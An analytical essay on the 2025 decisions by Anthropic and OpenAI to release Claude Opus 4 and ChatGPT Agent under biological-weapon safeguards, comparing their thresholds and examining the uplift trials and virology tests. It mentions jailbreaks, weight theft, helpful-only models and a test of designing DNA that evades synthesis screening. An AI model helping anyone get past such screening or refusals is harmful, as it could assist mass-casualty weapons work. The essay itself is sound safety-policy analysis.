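# The first declarations that released AI models might help make biological weapons: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025

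## What did Anthropic and OpenAI declare in 2025, and against what thresholds?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that July. Both AI systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT Agent can also browse the web and run code for its user. Each system was the first its maker released under protections meant for AI that might help people with modest scientific training make a biological weapon. Neither company said its model could actually give such help.

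Anthropic acted first, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never before applied to a released model (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). In its *System Card* (2025), a report published with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, and called the release under ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, came out under the older ASL-2 protections. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the new protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold.

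OpenAI followed on 17 July, announcing in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses this label for a model that could meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat. It applied the label although, it wrote, "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Fortune (2025) noted the next day that no earlier OpenAI product had carried the label. OpenAI then used nearly the same words for its next major model, GPT-5.

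Both declarations were precautionary. Each company promised to protect its model as if the model had crossed a danger threshold, but did not conclude that it had.

The declarations changed the companies' reason for considering a release safe. Until then, both had argued that their models lacked the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said that its "models' own limitations" had so far given the company confidence, and that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) still placed its model o3 below High, but warned that coming models would reach that level. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described that model as far enough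 below the threshold to need only ASL-2.

With Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, the companies stopped arguing that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. Safety now depended on the models refusing dangerous requests, monitors catching misuse, and nobody stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its refusals, matter much more when the developer can't rule out dangerous capabilities than when the model has none. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called the Opus 4 launch the first real test of Anthropic's policy, which seems fair given this reliance on safeguards.

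### The policies behind the declarations

Each company was applying a rulebook that it had written for itself. Anthropic published the first version of its rulebook in September 2023. The version in force for Opus 4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. (The company has since revised it: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.)

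Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. The protections come in numbered sets. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training a model to refuse harmful requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. Under ASL-3, Anthropic must make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and protect the weights against terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and most other attackers short of a state that targets the company specifically. Since October 2024 the ASL label has referred to the protections and not the model, although people often speak of "an ASL-3 model". Anthropic can therefore apply ASL-3 protections to a model without anyone having found that the model needs them.

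That possibility follows from where Anthropic placed the burden of proof. When a new model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed, the company has to build a case that the model is safely below each threshold. The case has four parts:

- a map of the likeliest and most serious routes to harm
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources cannot draw useful results out of it
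- a forecast of whether later improvements would change the picture

If the company cannot make this case, it commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then upgrade to ASL-3 and check that the model does not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor satisfy itself that they were not.

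Opus 4 fits that clause well, though Anthropic's account is slightly inconsistent. In the system card, the company ties ASL-3 to its inability to rule out the risk. In the announcement, it also says that it "proactively decided" on ASL-3 before the release, and that its policy allows a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. The upgrade can therefore be read as either required by the policy or voluntary. The protections are the same either way, but outsiders can infer less about what the model can do from an early, voluntary upgrade.

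One internal team at Anthropic tests the model and writes a report, and another criticises the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, then make the decision. Before a release goes ahead, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. Anthropic also promises to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2. If a model needs ASL-3 and the company cannot put it in place, the company may use stopgap measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model or, if the weakness is in security, delete the weights.

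OpenAI's framework covers similar risks but has a looser procedure. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before releasing a model that reaches High to outsiders, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, along with stronger security for the model itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

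OpenAI's framework gives its advisory group three possible responses to test results: find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's "act as though" clause. The closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal finding. The framework also allows "holistic judgment", which OpenAI seems to have used in the ChatGPT Agent decision, since it judged that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that small gains were adding up.

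Neither company's rules give a government or an outside evaluator a vote. Both companies also reserved the right to lower their own requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was lowering its requirements, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

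### The two thresholds side by side

Anthropic called its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI called its threshold High capability in the biological and chemical category. The two differ in almost every detail, though they are similar enough that press coverage tends to treat them as the same.

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High |
|---|---|---|
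| User | People with a basic science or engineering background, such as an undergraduate degree; funding and up to a year; no specialised expertise at the start | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Help | "Significantly" assisting them in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create threats |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats |
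| Harm in view | Chiefly the largest biological risks, such as pandemics | More likely and more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups |
| Comparison | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Next threshold | CBRN-4: substantial help to state weapons programmes | Critical: help to an expert with a novel threat, or a model that completes the work alone |

The two companies' thresholds describe nearly the same user, a novice. Here and in most of the literature on the subject, "novice" means a person with basic technical training but no expertise in making biological weapons, which excludes both complete beginners and trained virologists. Anthropic also specifies that this person has money and a year to work, while OpenAI doesn't specify a budget or a time limit.

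Both definitions use an adjective to specify the kind of help that counts. Anthropic conceded that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and said that it kept a confidential list of the abilities that would worry it. It also worded CBRN-3 differently in two parts of its policy. In the summary, the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the detailed appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Read strictly, the appendix sets a lower threshold, because substantial help with a single stage would be enough. OpenAI's definition refers only to creation.

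OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas CBRN-3 has no casualty figure. The ChatGPT Agent system card makes severe harm part of the threshold, which it describes as the ability to help a novice "create severe biological harm". That is arguably a higher bar than the framework's "known biological or chemical threats", some of which could kill far fewer than thousands.

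A model's help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could have managed without it, so the definition has to specify what "without it" means. OpenAI chose 2021 as its comparison date, before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic chose 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use, and did not say whether its "online resources" include them. It appears to exclude them, since its announcement describes the target of the new protections as help "additive to what is already possible without large language models". Because the comparison date is fixed, a company cannot excuse a new model on the ground that last year's was nearly as helpful. However, nobody can easily give test subjects the internet of 2021 or 2023, and Anthropic admits in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make.

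Since the thresholds differ, a model can cross one and not the other. Suppose a model gave a physics graduate significant help towards a radiological weapon but added nothing in biology or chemistry. It would cross CBRN-3, so Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 protections, but it would not be High in OpenAI's biological and chemical category. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. For those risks, it promises only to heighten safeguards in consultation with the government.

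The upper thresholds differ more. A model crosses CBRN-4, which Anthropic added to its policy on 31 March 2025, if it can raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections but had not yet worked out what those would be. A model reaches Critical in OpenAI's framework if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory tools and complete the whole process for a regulated or novel agent without human intervention. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic concluded before release that Opus 4 was well short of CBRN-4, and OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT Agent exceeded High.

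### Uplift and how companies test for it

The quantity in dispute is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers express it as a ratio or as a difference in scores. If a group with ordinary internet access averages 20% on a planning exercise and a group that also has the model averages 50%, the uplift is 2.5 times, or 30 percentage points. The two measures can give very different impressions. A rise from 2% to 6% is a threefold gain but only 4 percentage points, and the score is still very low.

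Released models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, so testing them for uplift would mostly measure their tendency to refuse. Both companies therefore also test helpful-only models, which are versions with the refusals removed. Anthropic explains in its policy that testers should assume jailbreaks and theft of the weights are possible, so the tests need to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

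Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not show that it is above it, just as passing a written driving exam is poor evidence that someone can drive. A rule-in test is harder, and a high score on it is meant to show that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually require trials with human participants, which makes them slow and costly, and most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. Some tests had cutoffs for both purposes. On one set of long virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled the dangerous ability out, a score over 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant that more evaluation was needed.

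OpenAI does not use these terms, but its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores at which a model may have reached a danger level. It can follow these tests with expert review or laboratory studies. OpenAI also warns that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A low score on any rule-out test is therefore reassuring only if the testers got close to the model's best performance, which is why Anthropic makes the effort to do so a separate part of its case.

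A model can thus do too well for a company to rule out the danger, even though nobody has shown that the danger exists. Both companies made their declarations in that situation. The declarations don't establish the onset date, the date from which AI models could materially help a novice cause mass-casualty biological harm. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 stopped relying on the absence of that ability, which may have emerged earlier, at about that time, or later.

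## What evidence led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before it knew how the model would perform. In February 2025 the company had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, judging it "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold. But the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that people wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model than without it, and that Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. The first results were also hard to interpret. Anthropic's testing team and the team that criticises its work went back and forth several times before the company settled on an assessment.

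After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next frontier model stronger protections even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it wanted to start early because it expected to keep revising them. Neither reason depended on what Opus 4 could do. The company then tested versions of Opus 4 throughout training, found that it could not rule out the danger, and launched the model while it was "still evaluating" whether ASL-3 was necessary.

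Anthropic planned to activate ASL-3 before it had the test results, so the scores it published are better evidence about Opus 4 than the activation itself. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, attributes the activation to improving test performance, but that explains only why Anthropic could not go back to ASL-2 in May.

### Did the policy require activation?

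Anthropic's announcement made the activation look both required and voluntary, and the policy behind it is also ambiguous on this point, though less so. The "act as though" clause is a commitment, but Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the clause that it might "choose to implement" the safeguards when it cannot rule out the risk.

Both descriptions are accurate if they apply to different moments, because the activation began as a voluntary measure and became mandatory. When Anthropic made its plan, Opus 4 had not failed an assessment, so the policy did not require Anthropic to act. By 22 May, Anthropic had tested the model and could not show that it was safely below the threshold, so the policy did not allow it to release the model under ASL-2.

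Anthropic's policy requires the stronger protections whenever the company cannot make the case that a model is below the threshold, even if the assessment is unfinished rather than failed. Otherwise a company could avoid the protections by testing slowly. Anthropic did say that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold, but the policy has no category for models still being assessed, and its goal is to finish testing within about a month.

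Without the early decision, the May results would have left Anthropic looking for stopgaps or delaying a major product. While the safeguards were still being finished, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers", and said the aim was to be "proactively prepared".

### The planning trial

Almost all the published evidence concerns biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with Anthropic, and Anthropic does not publish them.

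A trial with human participants came closest to measuring the threshold itself. Anthropic hired people through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Each participant had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its extended reasoning and research tools. Participants could use any software but received no advice on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

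Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

The control group averaged 25% (± 13), the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13), and the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11). Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. The gains are 38 and 17 percentage points.

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if uplift was at most 2.8 times, and held that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower cutoff, but Anthropic concluded that it was "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out ASL-3.

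That decision was reasonable, because the trial was too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the control group's true average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. Anthropic does not say in the card what its ± figures mean, but the uncertainty is large under either likely interpretation.

If ±13 marks a 95% interval, each average has a standard error of about 6.6 points. The standard error measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the true average. Here it is 27% of the control group's score and 11% of the Opus 4 group's. Combining these percentages (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives the ratio of the two scores a standard error of about 29%. The ratio's 95% range, calculated on a logarithmic scale because that suits ratios, is about 1.4 to 4.4.

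Now suppose that ±13 is a standard deviation, meaning the spread of individual scores, and that each group had nine people. The standard error of each average falls to 4.3 points, and the range for the ratio narrows to about 1.8 to 3.6. The same arithmetic works for Sonnet 4:

| Meaning of the ± figures | Opus 4: 95% range of the uplift ratio | Sonnet 4: 95% range of the uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
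| 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

Both ranges for Opus 4 include 2.8, and neither reaches 5. Neither includes 1, so the model very probably did help people with this exercise. Without any other information, there is roughly a one-in-three chance on either reading that the true ratio was above 2.8. (A third reading, that ±13 is itself a standard error, is hard to believe. Individual scores would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points, which is nearly impossible around an average of 25%.)

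Besides the sampling problem, the grading changed. In February, Sonnet 3.7 had produced an uplift of about 2.1 times in two runs of the trial. Outside participants went from 24% to 50% with the model, and Anthropic's own staff went from 27% to 57%. By May, Deloitte had updated its rubric, and the figure for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. The new rubric had reduced the model's measured uplift by more than a quarter, while Opus 4 was only about a tenth below the cutoff. Anthropic can fairly compare the two models on the new rubric, where Opus 4 did much better, but it is much less certain how either number relates to a fixed cutoff of 2.8.

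The upper cutoff may have been impossible to reach, as Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic associated significant added risk with an uplift of 5 times, and 5 times the control score of 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, no model could have recorded an uplift of more than 4 times. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so the rubric may allow scores above 100%.

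The company also offered an alternative upper cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the gain divided by the model-assisted score. They are probably right, because an uplift of 5 times is exactly 0.8 on that definition, but the two cutoffs would then be equivalent. Opus 4 would score 0.6. If raw uplift instead means the difference between the two scores, the model group would have needed 105% to reach the cutoff.

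In February, Anthropic had used a simpler rule alongside the ratios. It registered in advance that an average of 80% in the model group would indicate ASL-3 capability, while an average below 50% would suggest mistakes in several key steps. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, between the two thresholds. Unfortunately, Anthropic did not repeat this rule in the Opus 4 card, although it set a threshold that a model could at least have crossed.

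Both sets of ratios also came from an analysis of what would be dangerous in a realistic trial, where participants would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Anthropic applied the ratios to a written exercise, which it called a substantially weaker proxy, and described this choice as conservative. The choice is conservative if the model helps more with writing a plan than with carrying one out.

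Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical failure. A percentage score doesn't show this, because a plan can earn 63% of the marks and still fail at an essential step. The September account adds that people with Claude 4 models, and especially Opus 4, made "substantially fewer" such failures than the control group. The trial therefore supports only the limited claim that Opus 4 helped people without expertise write markedly better plans, none of which would have worked as written.

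Kaplan went further, telling Perrigo that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone using Opus 4 might be able to synthesise a virus of the kind that causes pandemics, though he also said the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test scores, and that it is unsure how scores translate into uplift. It gave no details of this probabilistic model, so outsiders can't check the most important step, from a score of 63% to a possible pandemic.

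### The other tests

The trial left Opus 4 in an uncertain region, and the rest of the results did not move it out. Anthropic's main ASL-3 tests, with the cutoffs it published, came out as follows:

| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
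| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA-screening task | A workable design that also gets past screening | None | None |
| LAB-Bench, four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to it |
| Deloitte red-teaming | No fixed cutoff | Substantially higher risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

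The two long virology tasks gave the most worrying scores. Anthropic built them with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. In each, the model uses software tools over many steps to plan a complex process from start to finish, including the laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, the only result in the table that crossed a rule-in cutoff.

That score, however, was the best of the model's five attempts. Reporting the best score makes sense for a rule-out test, where the tester wants to see the most a model can do, but it is weaker evidence that a novice could rely on the model, because a novice may not be able to tell which of the five answers is best. Anthropic made the same argument about another biology test in the same card, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not verify which answers were correct. The company did not publish an average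 for the virology task, and it concluded only that the two scores raised its "level of concern".

A middling virology score had not triggered ASL-3 before. In February, Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7% on a similar task, and Anthropic said the result could neither rule ASL-3 in nor out, then released the model under ASL-2. The scoring must have changed by May, when Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks, because Sonnet 4's scores of 0.55 and 0.64 are lower than 69.7%. The ranking of the three models is therefore more reliable than how far any of them scored from a cutoff.

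Other results pointed towards safety. Deloitte staff had written 33 questions on sensitive aspects of biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the model's answers with those of people holding relevant doctorates. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 questions, far short of the 27 that would have been alarming. It also did slightly worse than Anthropic's older models. A score that low on a rule-out test should have been reassuring, but Anthropic considered the human graders' marks unreliable and did not rely on it. That decision seems right, even though this was the clearest reassuring number in the card.

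The DNA-screening task tested whether a model could design genetic material that works and also escapes DNA-synthesis companies' checks. SecureBio wrote the task, and Anthropic ran it on ten pathogens. Each model designed material that either worked or escaped the checks, but none designed material that did both.

Two other tests were no longer very informative. Opus 4 beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, but Sonnet 3.7 had already done so. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 reached human level in three of the four sets and scored well below it in the fourth, which involves reading scientific figures. Anthropic had written in February that it no longer considered LAB-Bench a valid rule-out test, but used it again in May with the same cutoff.

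The remaining evidence came from red-teaming, in which experts question a model at length to see how much harmful help they can get. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days testing versions of Opus 4, including some helpful-only models. They reported substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but also found critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. Three months earlier, Deloitte had concluded that Sonnet 3.7's errors would have prevented success, without limiting that conclusion to "many actors". Several of the outside teams told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

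These judgments seem to have mattered a lot, since the numerical results were so mixed. They are also the hardest part of the evidence for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic published only a few sentences on the red-teaming, not the reports themselves. It also withheld some other thresholds and scores as too sensitive. Its decision-makers received the highest score that any version of the model had achieved during training, while the card mostly gives results for the released version.

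Ho and Berg reviewed this evidence three weeks after the launch. They concluded that existing tests, at Anthropic and elsewhere, do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still found Anthropic "largely justified", because the same tests make the danger plausible and cannot exclude it. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's policy required evidence of safety, which such mixed scores do not provide. The scores would also be a poor basis for announcing that the model had crossed the threshold.

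### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic's advance decision covered only its most advanced model, so it used test results to decide which protections Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as Opus 4, needed. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 had improved on Sonnet 3.7, but not by enough to need stronger protections.

Claude Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times, lower than Opus 4's and close to the 1.53 of its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's red-teamers thought it performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. It also scored lower than Opus 4 on both virology tasks. The two new models tied on the knowledge questions, and neither completed the DNA-screening task.

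The case for not applying ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 is good but has gaps. Both of the model's virology scores were above 0.50, in the range where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. A score below the rule-in cutoff doesn't show that a model is safely below the capability threshold, so Anthropic's correct statement that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic also wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.64 against a cutoff of 0.80.

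The planning trial is the stronger support, though its strength also depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations, the range for Sonnet 4 ends at 2.5 and the trial rules out an uplift of 2.8. If they are 95% intervals, the range extends to 3.0, leaving about a 5% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8, which most people would accept as ruling it out. But Anthropic called these results initial and said it had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one. It planned more testing and did not expect the results to change its decision.

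Ho and Berg observed that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra safety work. That incentive was weak for Opus 4, since Anthropic was going to apply the protections whatever the tests showed. It was stronger for Sonnet 4, where failing to rule out the risk would have meant extending ASL-3 to a second model. The Sonnet 4 decision therefore had the stronger case for an outside check, although nothing in the results suggests that Anthropic got it wrong, and the gap between the two models appears in quite different kinds of tests.

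### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed CBRN-3, so it also had to check the model against CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes. CBRN-4 concerns whether a model could help experts make something new, rather than help a novice follow known methods. Anthropic used three tests and called its work on the threat "still preliminary".

The first was a set of questions from SecureBio on unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, chosen as a safe stand-in for designing new weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.37 for Sonnet 4. Each score had a margin of error of 0.08 to 0.10, so the three are practically the same. All were well above the roughly 0.10 that SecureBio's researchers expected from human experts. Nobody knew what score would be dangerous, and Anthropic treated the lack of improvement as weak evidence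 against a large jump in ability.

For the second test, the technology firm Faculty.ai helped write six computing tasks on analyzing and engineering pathogens. Every model scored clearly below the rule-out cutoff on four tasks. Half of the two new models' outputs were above the lower cutoff on the fifth task, and a substantial number were above it on the sixth. Anthropic found that models could do well on some tasks by recalling or looking up published answers, which the tasks were not meant to measure. It judged that both new models were far from speeding up this kind of work.

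In the third test, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon ideas and designs with helpful-only versions of the model. The specialist found that the models gave some uplift in at least one place. Overall, Opus 4 seemed about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic already considered far from the ASL-4 threshold.

Anthropic said that it could "confidently" rule out ASL-4. The conclusion is plausible, since a model whose plans still contained critical errors would probably be of little help to a state weapons programme. But much of the argument, including the specialist's verdict, relies on comparisons with Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic itself pointed out the weakness of such comparisons when discussing the SecureBio questions. If a company clears each model because it is only a little better than the last one, small gains can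 add up to take its models past a threshold without anyone noticing. Anthropic therefore declined to treat those questions as strongly ruling out ASL-4.

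## What evidence led OpenAI to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability?

On 18 June 2025, a month before it applied the High label to ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI warned that "upcoming AI models" would reach that threshold in biology, but it gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it. He was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know well than about entirely new ones.

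OpenAI admitted in the same forecast that it would struggle to tell when a model had crossed the threshold. It wrote that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and can't definitively predict misuse. It was investing in laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. It was already adding safeguards because it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

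Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High capability. The system belongs to the same family as o3 and combines two earlier products, deep research, which gathers and summarises many web sources, and Operator, which controls a web browser. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025). Barak couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle to making biological weapons than to making nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought that ChatGPT Agent could narrow the knowledge gap if it had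 no protections.

### The argument from accumulation

OpenAI formally based its decision on a series of models, not a single test result. It wrote that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT Agent was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI believed that recent gains, which might each look minor in isolation, could together take a model across the threshold.

Anthropic had faced the same problem when it compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 to rule out ASL-4. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls it a "ratcheting" effect (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

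Suppose that a score of 50 on some test marks real danger, scores have a margin of error of 5 points, and each new model scores 2 points higher than the last. Nobody could reliably distinguish any model from its predecessor. If a company started with a model that scored 42 and cleared each new one for being about as capable as the one before, it would reach 52 after five more releases.

Under a footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model derived from one already found to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3 on many tests, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument for releasing it without the High safeguards. Instead, OpenAI treated the similarity as a reason for concern, because o3 was itself close to the High threshold.

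The argument from accumulation is a good reason to reject "no worse than the last model" as proof of safety. It also supports taking precautions well before the company thinks a model has probably crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had put the chance that ChatGPT Agent was High at only 20%, it would have been wrong to announce that the model had crossed the threshold, but given the scale of the potential harm, 20% would still have been far too high for a release without safeguards. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence and called this kind of precaution essential.

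However, the argument can't show which model crossed the threshold, because OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice and no test score corresponds to "meaningful". If o3 was on the cusp, the same reasoning could have justified treating o3 as High, or waiting for one more model. OpenAI did not explain why accumulation called for action in July rather than a few months earlier or later.

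The argument also depends heavily on its first premise, that the earlier models were just short of the High threshold, and OpenAI published no measurement of how close they were. If they were far below it, one small improvement would hardly matter, and if they were already above it, the designation came too late. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary published the week after the launch, accepted that the new system might be dangerous but complained that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 did not give novices meaningful uplift. It also found it very unclear how OpenAI infers a level of risk from test results, or which results would worry the company.

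OpenAI's next decision suggests that it did not think ChatGPT Agent had clearly crossed the High threshold. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High too, but wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of that capability. Its main reason was to prepare for future updates, which might be more capable. That is a sensible reason to apply safeguards early, but it has more to do with OpenAI's readiness than with what GPT-5 could do.

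### The capability tests

The published tests are relevant to both premises of OpenAI's argument. Comparisons with human experts give some idea of how close the models were to dangerous ability, and comparisons with earlier models show whether ChatGPT Agent was more capable. Where possible, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version that could browse the web.

| Test | Compared with people | Compared with earlier models |
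|---|---|---|
| Protocol troubleshooting: 108 written questions | Below the median PhD scientist (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) | Best so far |
| Tacit knowledge: multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) | Did not beat o3 |
| Virology troubleshooting: 350 questions with images | Above the human average (40%) | No gain |
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | No human score given | Above 20% at all five stages, as was o3 with browsing |
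| SecureBio's hard literature questions: 10 | No human score given | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

Among OpenAI's own tests, the protocol test showed the clearest improvement. Each question describes a common published laboratory procedure containing a serious error, gives the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI adapted the test from a multiple-choice version by the research organisation FutureHouse, and made it harder and more realistic by requiring short written answers. ChatGPT Agent scored higher than any earlier model but lower than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

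In April, OpenAI had reported a higher score of 43% on this test for an older model, a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing. That was just above the scientists' median. By July, OpenAI had revised the figure downwards after more work to remove contamination, which occurs when a model finds the answers online instead of working them out. The correction put every model back below the median, but it also shows how easily a browsing model's score can move from one side of the median to the other.

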